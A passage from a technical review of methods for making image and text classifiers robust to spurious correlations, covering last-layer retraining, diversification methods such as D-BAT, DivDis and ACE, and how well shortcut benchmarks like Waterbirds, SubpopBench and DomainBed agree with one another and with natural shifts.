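Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and that the original last layer computes 1 × bird + 2 × background. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background doesn't predict the label, so its weight in the new layer is near zero. If the bird feature's weight is still 1, the same picture scores about +1.

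Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds, from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA and from 65.9 to 74.7 percent on MultiNLI. These results are close to those of group DRO on the image datasets and three points lower on MultiNLI, with a fraction of the computation. Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data, so they needed group labels only for that data.

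The method can only reweight features that the network has learned. In another experiment, the researchers stacked a digit on top of a second picture and made the digit a perfect shortcut. The trained networks misclassified every picture in the worst group. When the second picture showed clothing, a new last layer still recovered the intended feature well. When it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than the digits 0 and 1, recovery was poor with a perfect shortcut but good when 1 percent of the training pictures were exceptions to the shortcut.

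Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data. They concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. That is plausible, since the shortcut stays in the frozen features and only its weight changes.

### When there are no labeled exceptions

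Last-layer retraining can work when the shortcut and the label are completely correlated in the main training set, but only if someone separately supplies labeled examples that break the correlation. HappyFaces and CoinRun have no such examples, which rules out both last-layer retraining and reweighting. IRM doesn't help either, because if two features both match the label perfectly in every environment, a classifier that uses either one is optimal in all of them.

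DivDis is a *diversification* method. These methods train several classifiers to fit the labeled data but disagree on unlabeled examples, in the hope that one of them will use the intended feature. The three best-known diversification methods require different amounts of disagreement, and therefore assume different mix rates.

D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues developed, demands the most. It trains one classifier in the ordinary way and then a second that contradicts it. If the two give an unlabeled example probabilities *p* and *q* of having label 1, the loss for that example is

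−log[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the classifiers disagree. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, this probability is 0.26 and the loss is 1.35. Lowering *q* to 0.2 raises the probability to 0.74 and cuts the loss to 0.30. The total loss reaches zero only if the classifiers disagree on every unlabeled example, as they should when the mix rate is 1. At lower mix rates, two perfect, fully confident classifiers would have an infinite loss on each example where the features agree.

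DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains its classifiers together, as separate output layers, or *heads*, on one shared network. It penalizes the *mutual information* between their predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other and is zero when they are statistically independent. A further term keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected one, so that a head can't satisfy the penalty by always giving the same answer. If label 1 is correct for a share *a* of the unlabeled examples according to one feature and a share *b* according to the other, independence implies a mix rate of

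*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

When both features are evenly balanced, they are independent at a mix rate of 0.5. For a completely correlated version of CelebA with a true mix rate of 0.5, Daniels and colleagues calculate that independence would require a mix rate of 0.59, because blond hair is much rarer than dark hair.

Their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), assumes only a lower bound on the mix rate. For each unlabeled example it multiplies head 1's probability for label 0 by head 2's probability for label 1, and selects the *k* examples with the highest products. It makes a second selection for the opposite combination. It then treats these guesses as if they were true labels. Writing ℓ(0 | *x*, head 1) for the negative logarithm of the probability that head 1 gives to label 0, the loss on the unlabeled data is the sum of

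- the average of ℓ(0 | *x*, head 1) + ℓ(1 | *x*, head 2) over the *k* examples most likely to be (0, 1);
- the average of ℓ(1 | *x*, head 1) + ℓ(0 | *x*, head 2) over the *k* examples most likely to be (1, 0).

ACE adds this to the ordinary loss of both heads on the labeled data. Suppose that for picture A, head 1 gives label 0 a probability of 0.6 and head 2 gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, while for picture B these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.42 and 0.09. With *k* = 1, ACE selects A, whose loss is 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87, and training makes the heads disagree about it more confidently. Picture B adds nothing to this part of the loss, so the heads can agree on it without increasing the loss.

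The lower bound determines *k*. In a batch of 64 unlabeled pictures, a bound of 0.1 split evenly between the two combinations selects three pictures for each, and a bound of 0.5 selects 16. Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero during training because early guesses are unreliable. They prove that the correct pair of classifiers reaches the lowest possible loss as long as the assumed rate for each combination is no higher than the true rate, but wrong pairs may reach it too. The correct pair also reaches the lowest possible loss in ordinary training, because ordinary training ignores the unlabeled data, but ordinary training doesn't separate the features.

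### How well ACE separates features

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with complete correlation. Three were simple, one made of points on a grid and two of digits joined to pictures of either clothing or vehicles. The others were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without the labeled exceptions. In the labeled MultiNLI data, every contradiction therefore contained a negation word and no other sentence pair did. The researchers set the mix rate of the unlabeled data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 and ran each configuration three times. They tried ACE with assumed bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

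Averaged over the datasets, ACE 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE 0.5 was the best at 0.5 and above. ACE 0.5 did badly when the true mix rate was below its bound, while ACE 0.1 lost accuracy as the mix rate rose. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as expected from their loss functions. On the three more realistic datasets, including the text dataset MultiNLI, ACE 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy across mix rates.

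The researchers also used ordinary Waterbirds, with its labeled exceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation for the worst group.

| Method | Assumed mix rate | Worst-group accuracy for the bird | Average accuracy for the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | At least 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 |
| DivDis | 0.5 if features are balanced | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 |
| ACE 0.1 | At least 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 |
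| Ordinary training | None | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 1 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on the worst group is small compared with the variation between runs, but its lead on the background is much larger, which suggests it separated the two features more cleanly. Bird and background conflict in half of the Waterbirds test pictures, a rate that suits both ACE 0.5 and DivDis.

The 20-point gap between these figures and the 91.4 percent for group DRO is not a reliable measure of what group labels add, because the baselines differ too much. On Waterbirds, ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 51.1 percent here, 60.0 or 63.7 percent in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, and 74.9 percent in those of Kirichenko and colleagues. ACE 0.5 gained 19.8 points over its own baseline, and last-layer retraining gained 18.0 over its own. Much of the apparent difference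 between methods could come from how long each team trained its networks and how it chose the settings.

ACE has an advantage here because its settings can be tuned without labels from the new distribution. Daniels and colleagues chose its learning rate and similar settings using its combined loss on held-out data from both distributions, which tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. Lower loss on the labeled data alone went with higher test error.

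They did use true test labels, which they call oracle data, for two other purposes. One was to decide which head to score as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier. This is fairly mild help, because a person could match two well-separated heads to their tasks from a few labeled examples. The other was to set a threshold in a procedure for estimating the mix rate. The researchers ran ACE with many assumed bounds and looked for the point where the validation loss began to climb, but they chose how large a rise counted as a climb after seeing the true mix rates and the test results. Nobody knows yet whether the same threshold would work on other data.

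The paper names two fundamental limitations of ACE. The method is sensitive to the assumed lower bound, and its heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the labeled data, so disagreement is not always enough to find the intended feature. The paper's early test on detecting tampered measurements in language models raises the same concern. Two of the six authors are affiliated with Aligned AI, which partly funded the work, and the paper describes the method as patent pending, so independent replication would be useful.

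### Disagreement also depends on the network

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* explains why disagreement alone is such a weak requirement. Take two unlabeled pictures whose correct labels are both 1. Three classifiers could label them 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 0 and 0. Any two of these agree on at most one picture, so they are as diverse as the methods require, yet none gets more than one picture right. The paper proves that for any number of pictures *n*, there can be 2*n* − 1 such classifiers, none better than chance. If a diversification method finds the intended feature with only two classifiers, much of its success must come from the network's inductive biases.

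The experiments support this. On the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on a dataset of household objects, the best combination of architecture and prior training beat the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points. No combination was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would do well. Adding classifiers didn't make up for a worse network. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1 percent with either two classifiers or five.

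The right network also depends on the unlabeled data. To show this, the researchers used a collection of small photographs and two false rules, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a convolutional network tends to learn. They kept only training pictures that both false rules labeled correctly. They then made two sets of unlabeled pictures, and in each set one of the false rules was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

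| Network | Unlabeled data where the simple network's rule is always wrong | Unlabeled data where the convolutional network's rule is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 89.2% | 55.4% |
| Convolutional | 56.7% | 77.0% |

The figures are D-BAT's accuracy on new pictures from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones, where guessing would score 50 percent. D-BAT's second classifier contradicts the first on everything, so it finds the correct rule only if the first is always wrong. The researchers tested only D-BAT in this experiment, although they expect DivDis to behave similarly. The case is artificial, but it means that a benchmark ranking of diversification methods may hold only for one pairing of network and unlabeled data. A team that changes either would have reason to rerun the comparison.

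### Information that deployment doesn't supply

Group labels are available for some known shortcuts. For example, a hospital usually knows which scanner took an X-ray and could record it for every training example. But people can't label a shortcut they haven't noticed. Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, found that even the group labels in standard benchmark datasets don't fully capture the spurious correlations in the data.

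Methods presented as working without group labels often need them for tuning. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one network to find likely exceptions and gives these more weight when training a second. It reached 86.7 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels for the training pictures, but its developers chose its settings using group labels in the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly all methods in this field do something similar, and argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model, not just to tune it. Nguyen and colleagues add that the validation sets rely on unrealistic assumptions about how the data will shift, and that changing the shift in the validation set can change how well a method performs.

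Diversification avoids most of this labeling but needs examples in which the features disagree. For a shift that hasn't happened yet, developers would have to guess what it will look like and collect or construct such examples. If they wait for examples from use, the shortcut will remain unresolved while the system is running. The examples may also be rare. The lowest mix rate in the ACE experiments was 0.1, or about six conflicting pictures in a batch of 64. If the features disagreed in one input out of 1,000, only about one batch in 16 would contain a conflict. An assumed bound of 0.1 would still make ACE treat several examples in every batch as conflicts.

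## Whether constructed benchmarks agree with one another

A developer who has the information that several methods need must still choose between them, usually by looking at published benchmark scores. This works only if different benchmarks favor roughly the same methods. To find out, researchers score many methods on two benchmarks and correlate the scores. With *x* and *y* as one method's scores on the two benchmarks, and x̄ and ȳ as the averages over all methods, the usual measure is Pearson's correlation,

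*r* = sum of (*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) ÷ √[sum of (*x* − x̄)² × sum of (*y* − ȳ)²].

The Pearson correlation between two sets of scores is 1 if they rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

The correlation between two benchmarks is very imprecise when it is computed from few methods. Suppose the correlation across 22 methods is 0.4. The standard way to get a 95 percent interval is to convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], which is 0.424 here. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3) = 1/√19 = 0.229, so the interval for *z* runs from 0.424 − 1.96 × 0.229 = −0.026 to 0.873. Converting back gives a correlation between about −0.03 and 0.70, so the two benchmarks might be unrelated or might agree rather well. Estimating the correlation to within 0.1 either way would take about 270 methods.

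Even this is optimistic, because the calculation treats the methods as independent and many of them are close relatives.

### The SubpopBench scores

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced SubpopBench in *Change is Hard*, comparing 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings for each method and reran the best one with three random seeds, training over 10,000 models in all. Treating the methods equally matters because their original papers used such different baselines.

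Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ between training and test data:

- *spurious correlation*, the shortcut problem in Waterbirds;
- *attribute imbalance*, where some attribute values are rare in training;
- *class imbalance*, where some labels are rare;
- *attribute generalization*, where the test includes attribute values that training did not.

Real datasets usually mix spurious correlation, class imbalance, attribute imbalance and attribute generalization. Without group labels, the methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy under the first two, barely helped with attribute imbalance, and did slightly worse than ordinary training under attribute generalization. Gains also varied widely between two chest X-ray datasets. The best method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7 to 75.8 percent on CheXpert, but the best gain on MIMIC-CXR was 0.1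 points.

The researchers then balanced the training data separately for a network's final classifier and for the representation that feeds it. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
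| Representation | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Last-layer retraining changes only the classifier, so it should do well on Waterbirds and poorly on a dataset dominated by attribute imbalance. Benchmarks that contain different problems can therefore disagree, even if each measures its own problem correctly.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct, and worst-case precision is that share for the label where it is lowest. For a hospital worried about false alarms, the best method by worst-group accuracy could be a poor choice.

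### A correlation that depends on one method

Bell and colleagues correlated published SubpopBench scores for 22 methods between datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of objects, animals and plants in six contexts such as grass or water. Deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method, ranked best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. Scores weren't bunched near a ceiling on either dataset, averaging 78.4 percent on Waterbirds (standard deviation 6.2) and 37.8 percent on NICO++ (standard deviation 5.8). Bell and colleagues saw similar disagreement within WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural distribution shifts.

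NICO++ has at least one group with no training pictures, which reweighting cannot make up for, so its disagreement with Waterbirds is less surprising. The disagreement is also less certain than it looks. Yang and colleagues published another set of scores, for 17 methods without group labels, in which deep feature reweighting is the best method on both datasets. The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ in those scores is 0.39, or −0.12 if deep feature reweighting is left out.

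Noise accounts for some of the disagreement between benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is the accuracy on the worst of 360 combinations of object and context. In the scores without group labels, the standard deviation between three runs of ordinary training was 4.1 points, more than the 3.1 points between the 17 methods. If half the variance in a benchmark's scores were noise, its expected correlation with a noiseless test of the same thing would be √0.5, or about 0.71. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a useful correction for language model tests. It measures how much model rankings on a full test set differ from rankings on a smaller part of the same set, and treats only disagreement beyond that level as a sign of low convergent validity.

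### Three requirements and the statistic K

Disagreement alone doesn't show which benchmark to distrust, so Bell and colleagues set three requirements. The first is *ERM failure*, which means ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. The second is *discriminative power*, which means different methods must get different worst-group accuracies. The third is *convergent validity*, which here means a benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and also disagree with dissimilar ones.

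The failure requirement excludes tests that contain no real shortcut problem. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests lack one, which would explain why ordinary training often performs best on them.

To define similarity, Bell and colleagues wanted a number that reflects how often the shortcut goes with the label, how easily a network can learn the shortcut and how easily it can learn the intended feature. The number of matching pictures covers only the first of these. If every background in Waterbirds became random noise, the record of which bird had which background would stay the same, but no network could use it. Their statistic compares two trained models:

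K = log [P(correct labels in the worst test group | reweighted model) ÷ P(the same labels | ordinary model)].

If reweighting raises the probability of the correct label for a single picture from 0.20 to 0.75, K is 1.32 (using natural logarithms), which is the published value for Waterbirds. If reweighting lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.25, K is −0.47, the published value for NICO++.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
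|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
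| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | – | – |

The spreads are standard deviations of accuracy. The last column shows how fast agreement falls as the difference in K between two benchmarks grows. For Waterbirds, the correlation with another benchmark drops by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. Bell and colleagues made two of the datasets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds. In Animals vs. Plants, the shortcut is the continent where the photograph was taken, which networks can hardly detect. The researchers conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail on convergent validity.

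K changed as expected when the data changed. It rose as Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA or added noise to the birds, and it fell as they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave nearly the same values (correlation 0.97), and changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference.

The validity test built on K is weaker. K measures how much reweighting helps the worst group, and several of the 22 methods are variants of reweighting. Datasets with similar K will therefore tend to rank those variants similarly, even if the datasets otherwise differ. Each slope is also estimated from only a handful of other benchmarks. For Waterbirds, one of these is a near copy with the same K, so agreement at zero distance is almost certain.

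The verdict on MultiNLI is especially doubtful. Bell and colleagues state that K values from different base models can't be compared, and they used one network for images and another for text. The only other text dataset in the table is CivilComments, and one comparison isn't enough to fit a slope, so MultiNLI's failing score must come from comparisons with image datasets, which they rule out. They don't state a cutoff for discriminative power either. ImageNetBG fails with a spread of 2.16 points, while Animals vs. Plants passes with 2.96.

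### Does the closest benchmark pick the best method?

Bell and colleagues propose using K to choose a method for a new dataset. The user calculates the dataset's K, finds the valid benchmark with the closest value, and uses the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of this procedure with that of two simpler rules. One rule always uses Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks. The other always uses ReSample, which draws equally from every group and had the best average over the valid benchmarks.

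| New dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 | Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 | MetaShift |
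| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 | NICO++ |

Bell and colleagues count the recipe as best in five of the eight cases, including a tie with ReSample on NICO++. If the three rules were equally good, any given one would be best in at least five of the eight cases about 9 percent of the time by chance.

The margins are a bigger problem. On average over the eight datasets, the recipe beat group DRO by 0.35 points and lost to ReSample by 0.49. The loss came from MetaShift, where the recipe did 7.7 points worse than ReSample. MetaShift, with a K of 0.18, was poorly matched to colored MNIST, whose K of 0.80 was only slightly closer than that of NICO++ on the other side.

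Most of the gains are no larger than the differences that random seeds often produce. The NICO++ scores in the table are 2.2 points apart. If the worst group had 15 test pictures, classifying one more of them correctly in one of three runs would add that much to the average. The Waterbirds gain came from matching the dataset with a near copy of itself, which nobody with a new dataset will have.

Dollar Street, the most realistic case, consists of photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by geographic region. The recipe gained 0.6 points over group DRO and 0.44 over ReSample. Dollar Street's K is low, and Bell and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may not be the main reason models do badly on some regions. If so, the result is weak evidence about shortcut benchmarks, even though Dollar Street is the only case that resembles a practical decision.

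The recipe also requires group labels, because calculating K uses them to reweight the training data and to find the worst group in the test data. A team with both sets of labels could instead try several methods on its own data and compare them directly. Using K avoids training all those models, which may be worthwhile, but a team that can run the comparison will learn more from it. For a team that can't, ReSample looks like the safer default, since it was never more than about two points behind the recipe on any dataset.

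### When tuned ordinary training keeps up

Some of the apparent benefit of special methods comes from weak baselines. Bell and colleagues cite *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) as finding that well-tuned ordinary training can be surprisingly robust. Its later version, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, by Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), compares ordinary training with eight special methods on five datasets, again with 16 tuning trials per method. Ordinary training reached 80.1 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 20 points above Sagawa and colleagues' standard network and only three below Just Train Twice.

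That doesn't carry over to harder data. Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoSun, a dataset of images showing four types of place. The task is to recognize the type of place, and the shortcut is an object that an image generator added, such as a ball in a recreational scene. Tuned ordinary training scored 29.3 percent on it.

| Method | Waterbirds | Rank | SpuCoSun | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 91.6 | 1 | 62.2 | 7 |
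| Deep feature reweighting | 90.6 | 2 | 67.3 | 4 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 3 | 67.6 | 3 |
| Group balancing | 88.1 | 4 | 69.9 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 85.7 | 5 | 65.5 | 6 |
| SSA | 85.1 | 6 | 68.7 | 2 |
| EIIL | 83.5 | 7 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1 | 8 | 55.8 | 8 |
| Ordinary training | 80.1 | 9 | 29.3 | 9 |

A rank correlation measures agreement using only the order of the methods. It equals 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²)/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods. The squared differences here add up to 70, so the rank correlation is 1 − 420/720 = 0.42. Every other pair of the five datasets has a higher correlation, from about 0.53 to 0.85, which looks much better than the SubpopBench results.

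Much of the agreement between Waterbirds and SpuCoSun comes from the lowest-ranked methods. Without ordinary training and Just Train Twice, the squared rank differences among the remaining seven methods still add up to 70, and the rank correlation is 1 − 420/336 = −0.25. Seven methods are too few to establish a real reversal, but someone who used Waterbirds to choose among them would have picked Spare, which is the worst of the seven on SpuCoSun. All five datasets support the more modest conclusion that ordinary training comes last.

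Joshi and colleagues traced part of Spare's fall to how quickly a network learns the shortcut. Spare has no group labels, so it infers the groups from what the network learns early in training. In SpuCoSun, the ball can be a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball. The researchers made a second version, changing only the ball so that it is always a golf ball, which a network learns sooner. Spare came second on that version, while group balancing, the winner on SpuCoSun, tied for sixth. Most scores on the golf-ball version are within a few points of each other, so the exact ranks mean little, but Spare scored about four points lower on SpuCoSun and Just Train Twice about eight points lower.

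The benchmarks differ in the networks used as well as in their shortcuts. Joshi and colleagues used the same architecture throughout but pretrained it on ImageNet for Waterbirds and on captioned pictures for SpuCoSun, so pretraining rather than the datasets may explain some of the disagreement.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) show in *Spawrious* how much the choice of network can affect a benchmark's results. Spawrious consists of about 152,000 generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. The researchers tuned six methods with much the same procedure as DomainBed, an earlier benchmark on which ordinary training did about as well as its rivals. On Spawrious, however, ordinary training with a larger network, ResNet-50, averaged 70.2 percent on the shifted test data, 7.3 points behind the best method. MMD-AAE, which pushes the features from different environments toward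 the same distribution, was the best method with a smaller network, ResNet-18, but second worst with ResNet-50, level with ordinary training.

Lynch and colleagues chose the final combinations of breeds and backgrounds partly by how badly ordinary training did on them, which may exaggerate how poorly it performs. The choice of combination also affects how methods rank. In the versions where two breeds share two backgrounds, ordinary training with ResNet-50 came second on the easy combination and IRM came last. On the medium combination, IRM came first and ordinary training came last, 15 points behind. The two combinations used the same breeds, backgrounds and image generator, and differed only in which backgrounds were assigned to which breeds.

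*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a theoretical account that would predict some of this pattern. It argues that colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds suit methods that use group information because the shortcuts in those datasets are simple and shift strongly, whereas the subtler shifts in DomainBed can violate the conditions those methods need. In its experiments, the size of a gain also depended on the amount of data. On a version of colored MNIST, IRM beat ordinary training by three points with 500 training examples and by one point with 2,000.

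### Later tests of the same idea

Nobody seems to have repeated the K recipe on new datasets, but two studies from 2026 bear on its assumptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods with little data. For four of its five datasets, it used 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and the smallest groups had eight training and two validation pictures. With two pictures, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so it is nearly useless for choosing settings. The SubpopBench version of Waterbirds has 1,199 validation pictures, so a ranking based on careful tuning with those may not hold in a clinic that has 200.

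Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in their study. It alters images until the model changes its answer, has a teacher check whether the true label has changed too, and trains the model on the images whose label hasn't. Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse. Delzer and Bender used an unbiased model as the teacher, whereas a clinic would need an expert, and Bender helped develop the method, so this ranking also needs to be checked by independent researchers.

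Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent validity far more widely, across 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models alike, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. The study ranked finished models instead of training methods, so its results don't test the shortcut benchmarks directly.

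Desai and colleagues also note that convergent validity traditionally means comparing a new test with an already validated one, and that hardly any AI benchmarks have been validated. Two tests may disagree because one is bad or because they measure different things that share a name. Agreement can also be misleading. In their data, benchmarks with the same answer and scoring format tended to rank models alike, and a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. Waterbirds and Citybirds share far more than a format, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between Waterbirds and a set of hospital scans would be.

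## Whether success carries over to natural shifts

A direct test of whether success carries over runs the same methods, with the same tuning, on constructed shortcuts and on natural shifts. In the few such comparisons, methods that beat ordinary training on colored MNIST usually don't beat it on more natural data, and sometimes do worse. Researchers disagree about why. Shortcuts may do little harm in most natural shifts, or the natural datasets may be bad at revealing the harm.

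### The same methods on digits and photographs

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare methods for *domain generalization*, which means training on several environments and testing on a new one. The first version compares ordinary training with eight domain generalization methods on seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits, are constructed. The other five contain images that differ in source or style, such as photographs and sketches, or wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations.

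The researchers held out each environment in turn, trained on the others and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all. They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings:

- by accuracy on held-back examples from the training environments;
- by average accuracy when each training environment in turn is left out of training;
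- by accuracy on examples from the test environment, which developers would not normally have.

The table shows percent accuracy when the researchers chose settings using the test environment. The last column averages the published scores for the five non-digit datasets.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Five natural datasets |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| MMD | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| C-DANN | 62.0 | 64.3 |
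| Group DRO | 61.2 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary training | 58.5 | 65.3 |
| Mixup | 58.4 | 65.4 |
| MLDG | 58.4 | 65.4 |
| DANN | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 57.6 | 65.6 |

Across the nine methods, the correlation between the columns is −0.78, or −0.51 without IRM. Nine methods are too few to establish a negative relation, especially since the natural averages all lie within 2.5 points of each other. But anyone choosing a method by its colored MNIST result would have picked IRM, which did worst of the nine on the natural datasets.

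IRM's lead on colored MNIST also depends on how the researchers chose its settings. When they chose settings using held-back training examples instead, all nine methods scored between 51.5 and 52.0 percent, presumably because that selection rule favors settings that make a network rely on color. Under the same rule, ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent over all seven datasets, and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

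In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, ordinary training reached 85.7 percent on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The best earlier result for any method was 84.5. The researchers credit the improvement partly to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the pictures. They add that rival methods might improve with the same changes.

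One reason constructed and natural tests can disagree is that they may treat data augmentation differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features, since a network trained on randomly recolored pictures learns to ignore color. They used color changes on the natural datasets, where a developer would be free to do so. They used no augmentation on the digit datasets, because the designers know in advance which feature will generalize and using that knowledge would defeat the purpose of the test. Colored MNIST therefore measures how well a method works without the simplest remedy, which is to recolor the images.

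DomainBed's natural datasets are not very realistic either. Its creators observe that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect labeled cartoons, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, provides this kind of data. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from several hospitals, satellite images and wildlife photographs. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still have large performance gaps on natural shifts.

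Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, are more optimistic. They trained over 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on four simple synthetic datasets and two from WILDS (the tissue slides and the wildlife photographs). Pretraining and augmentation often gave large gains over ordinary training. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, the most consistent method used a network called CycleGAN to redraw pictures with a different value of the shortcut attribute. However, the best method varied between datasets and shifts, and they found no easy way to choose one in advance. They created the shifts themselves, even in the WILDS data, by choosing two recorded attributes and controlling how often the two occurred together. Their results therefore show that some methods work on artificial shifts in natural images, but leave open whether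 those methods work on natural shifts.

Better scores on natural benchmarks can come from pretraining as well as from better methods. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues note that recent methods start from networks pretrained on web-scale data, which has raised scores dramatically. They say it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the methods themselves. Comparing an old method's score on colored MNIST with a new method's score on hospital data would have the same problem.

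### Changed correlations and unfamiliar inputs

A method may also fail to carry over because the natural dataset contains a different kind of shift. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. In a *correlation shift*, a feature occurs in both the training and test data but its relation to the label changes, as color does in colored MNIST. In a *diversity shift*, a feature occurs in only one of them, for example when a network trained on photographs receives sketches.

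They define a number between 0 and 1 for each. Let *p* stand for probabilities in the training data, *q* for probabilities in the test data, and *z* for the value of a feature that doesn't determine the label. Then

diversity shift = ½ × the integral of |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| over values that occur in only one of the two;

correlation shift = ½ × the integral, over values that occur in both, of √(*p*(*z*) × *q*(*z*)) × the sum over labels *y* of |*p*(*y* | *z*) − *q*(*y* | *z*)|.

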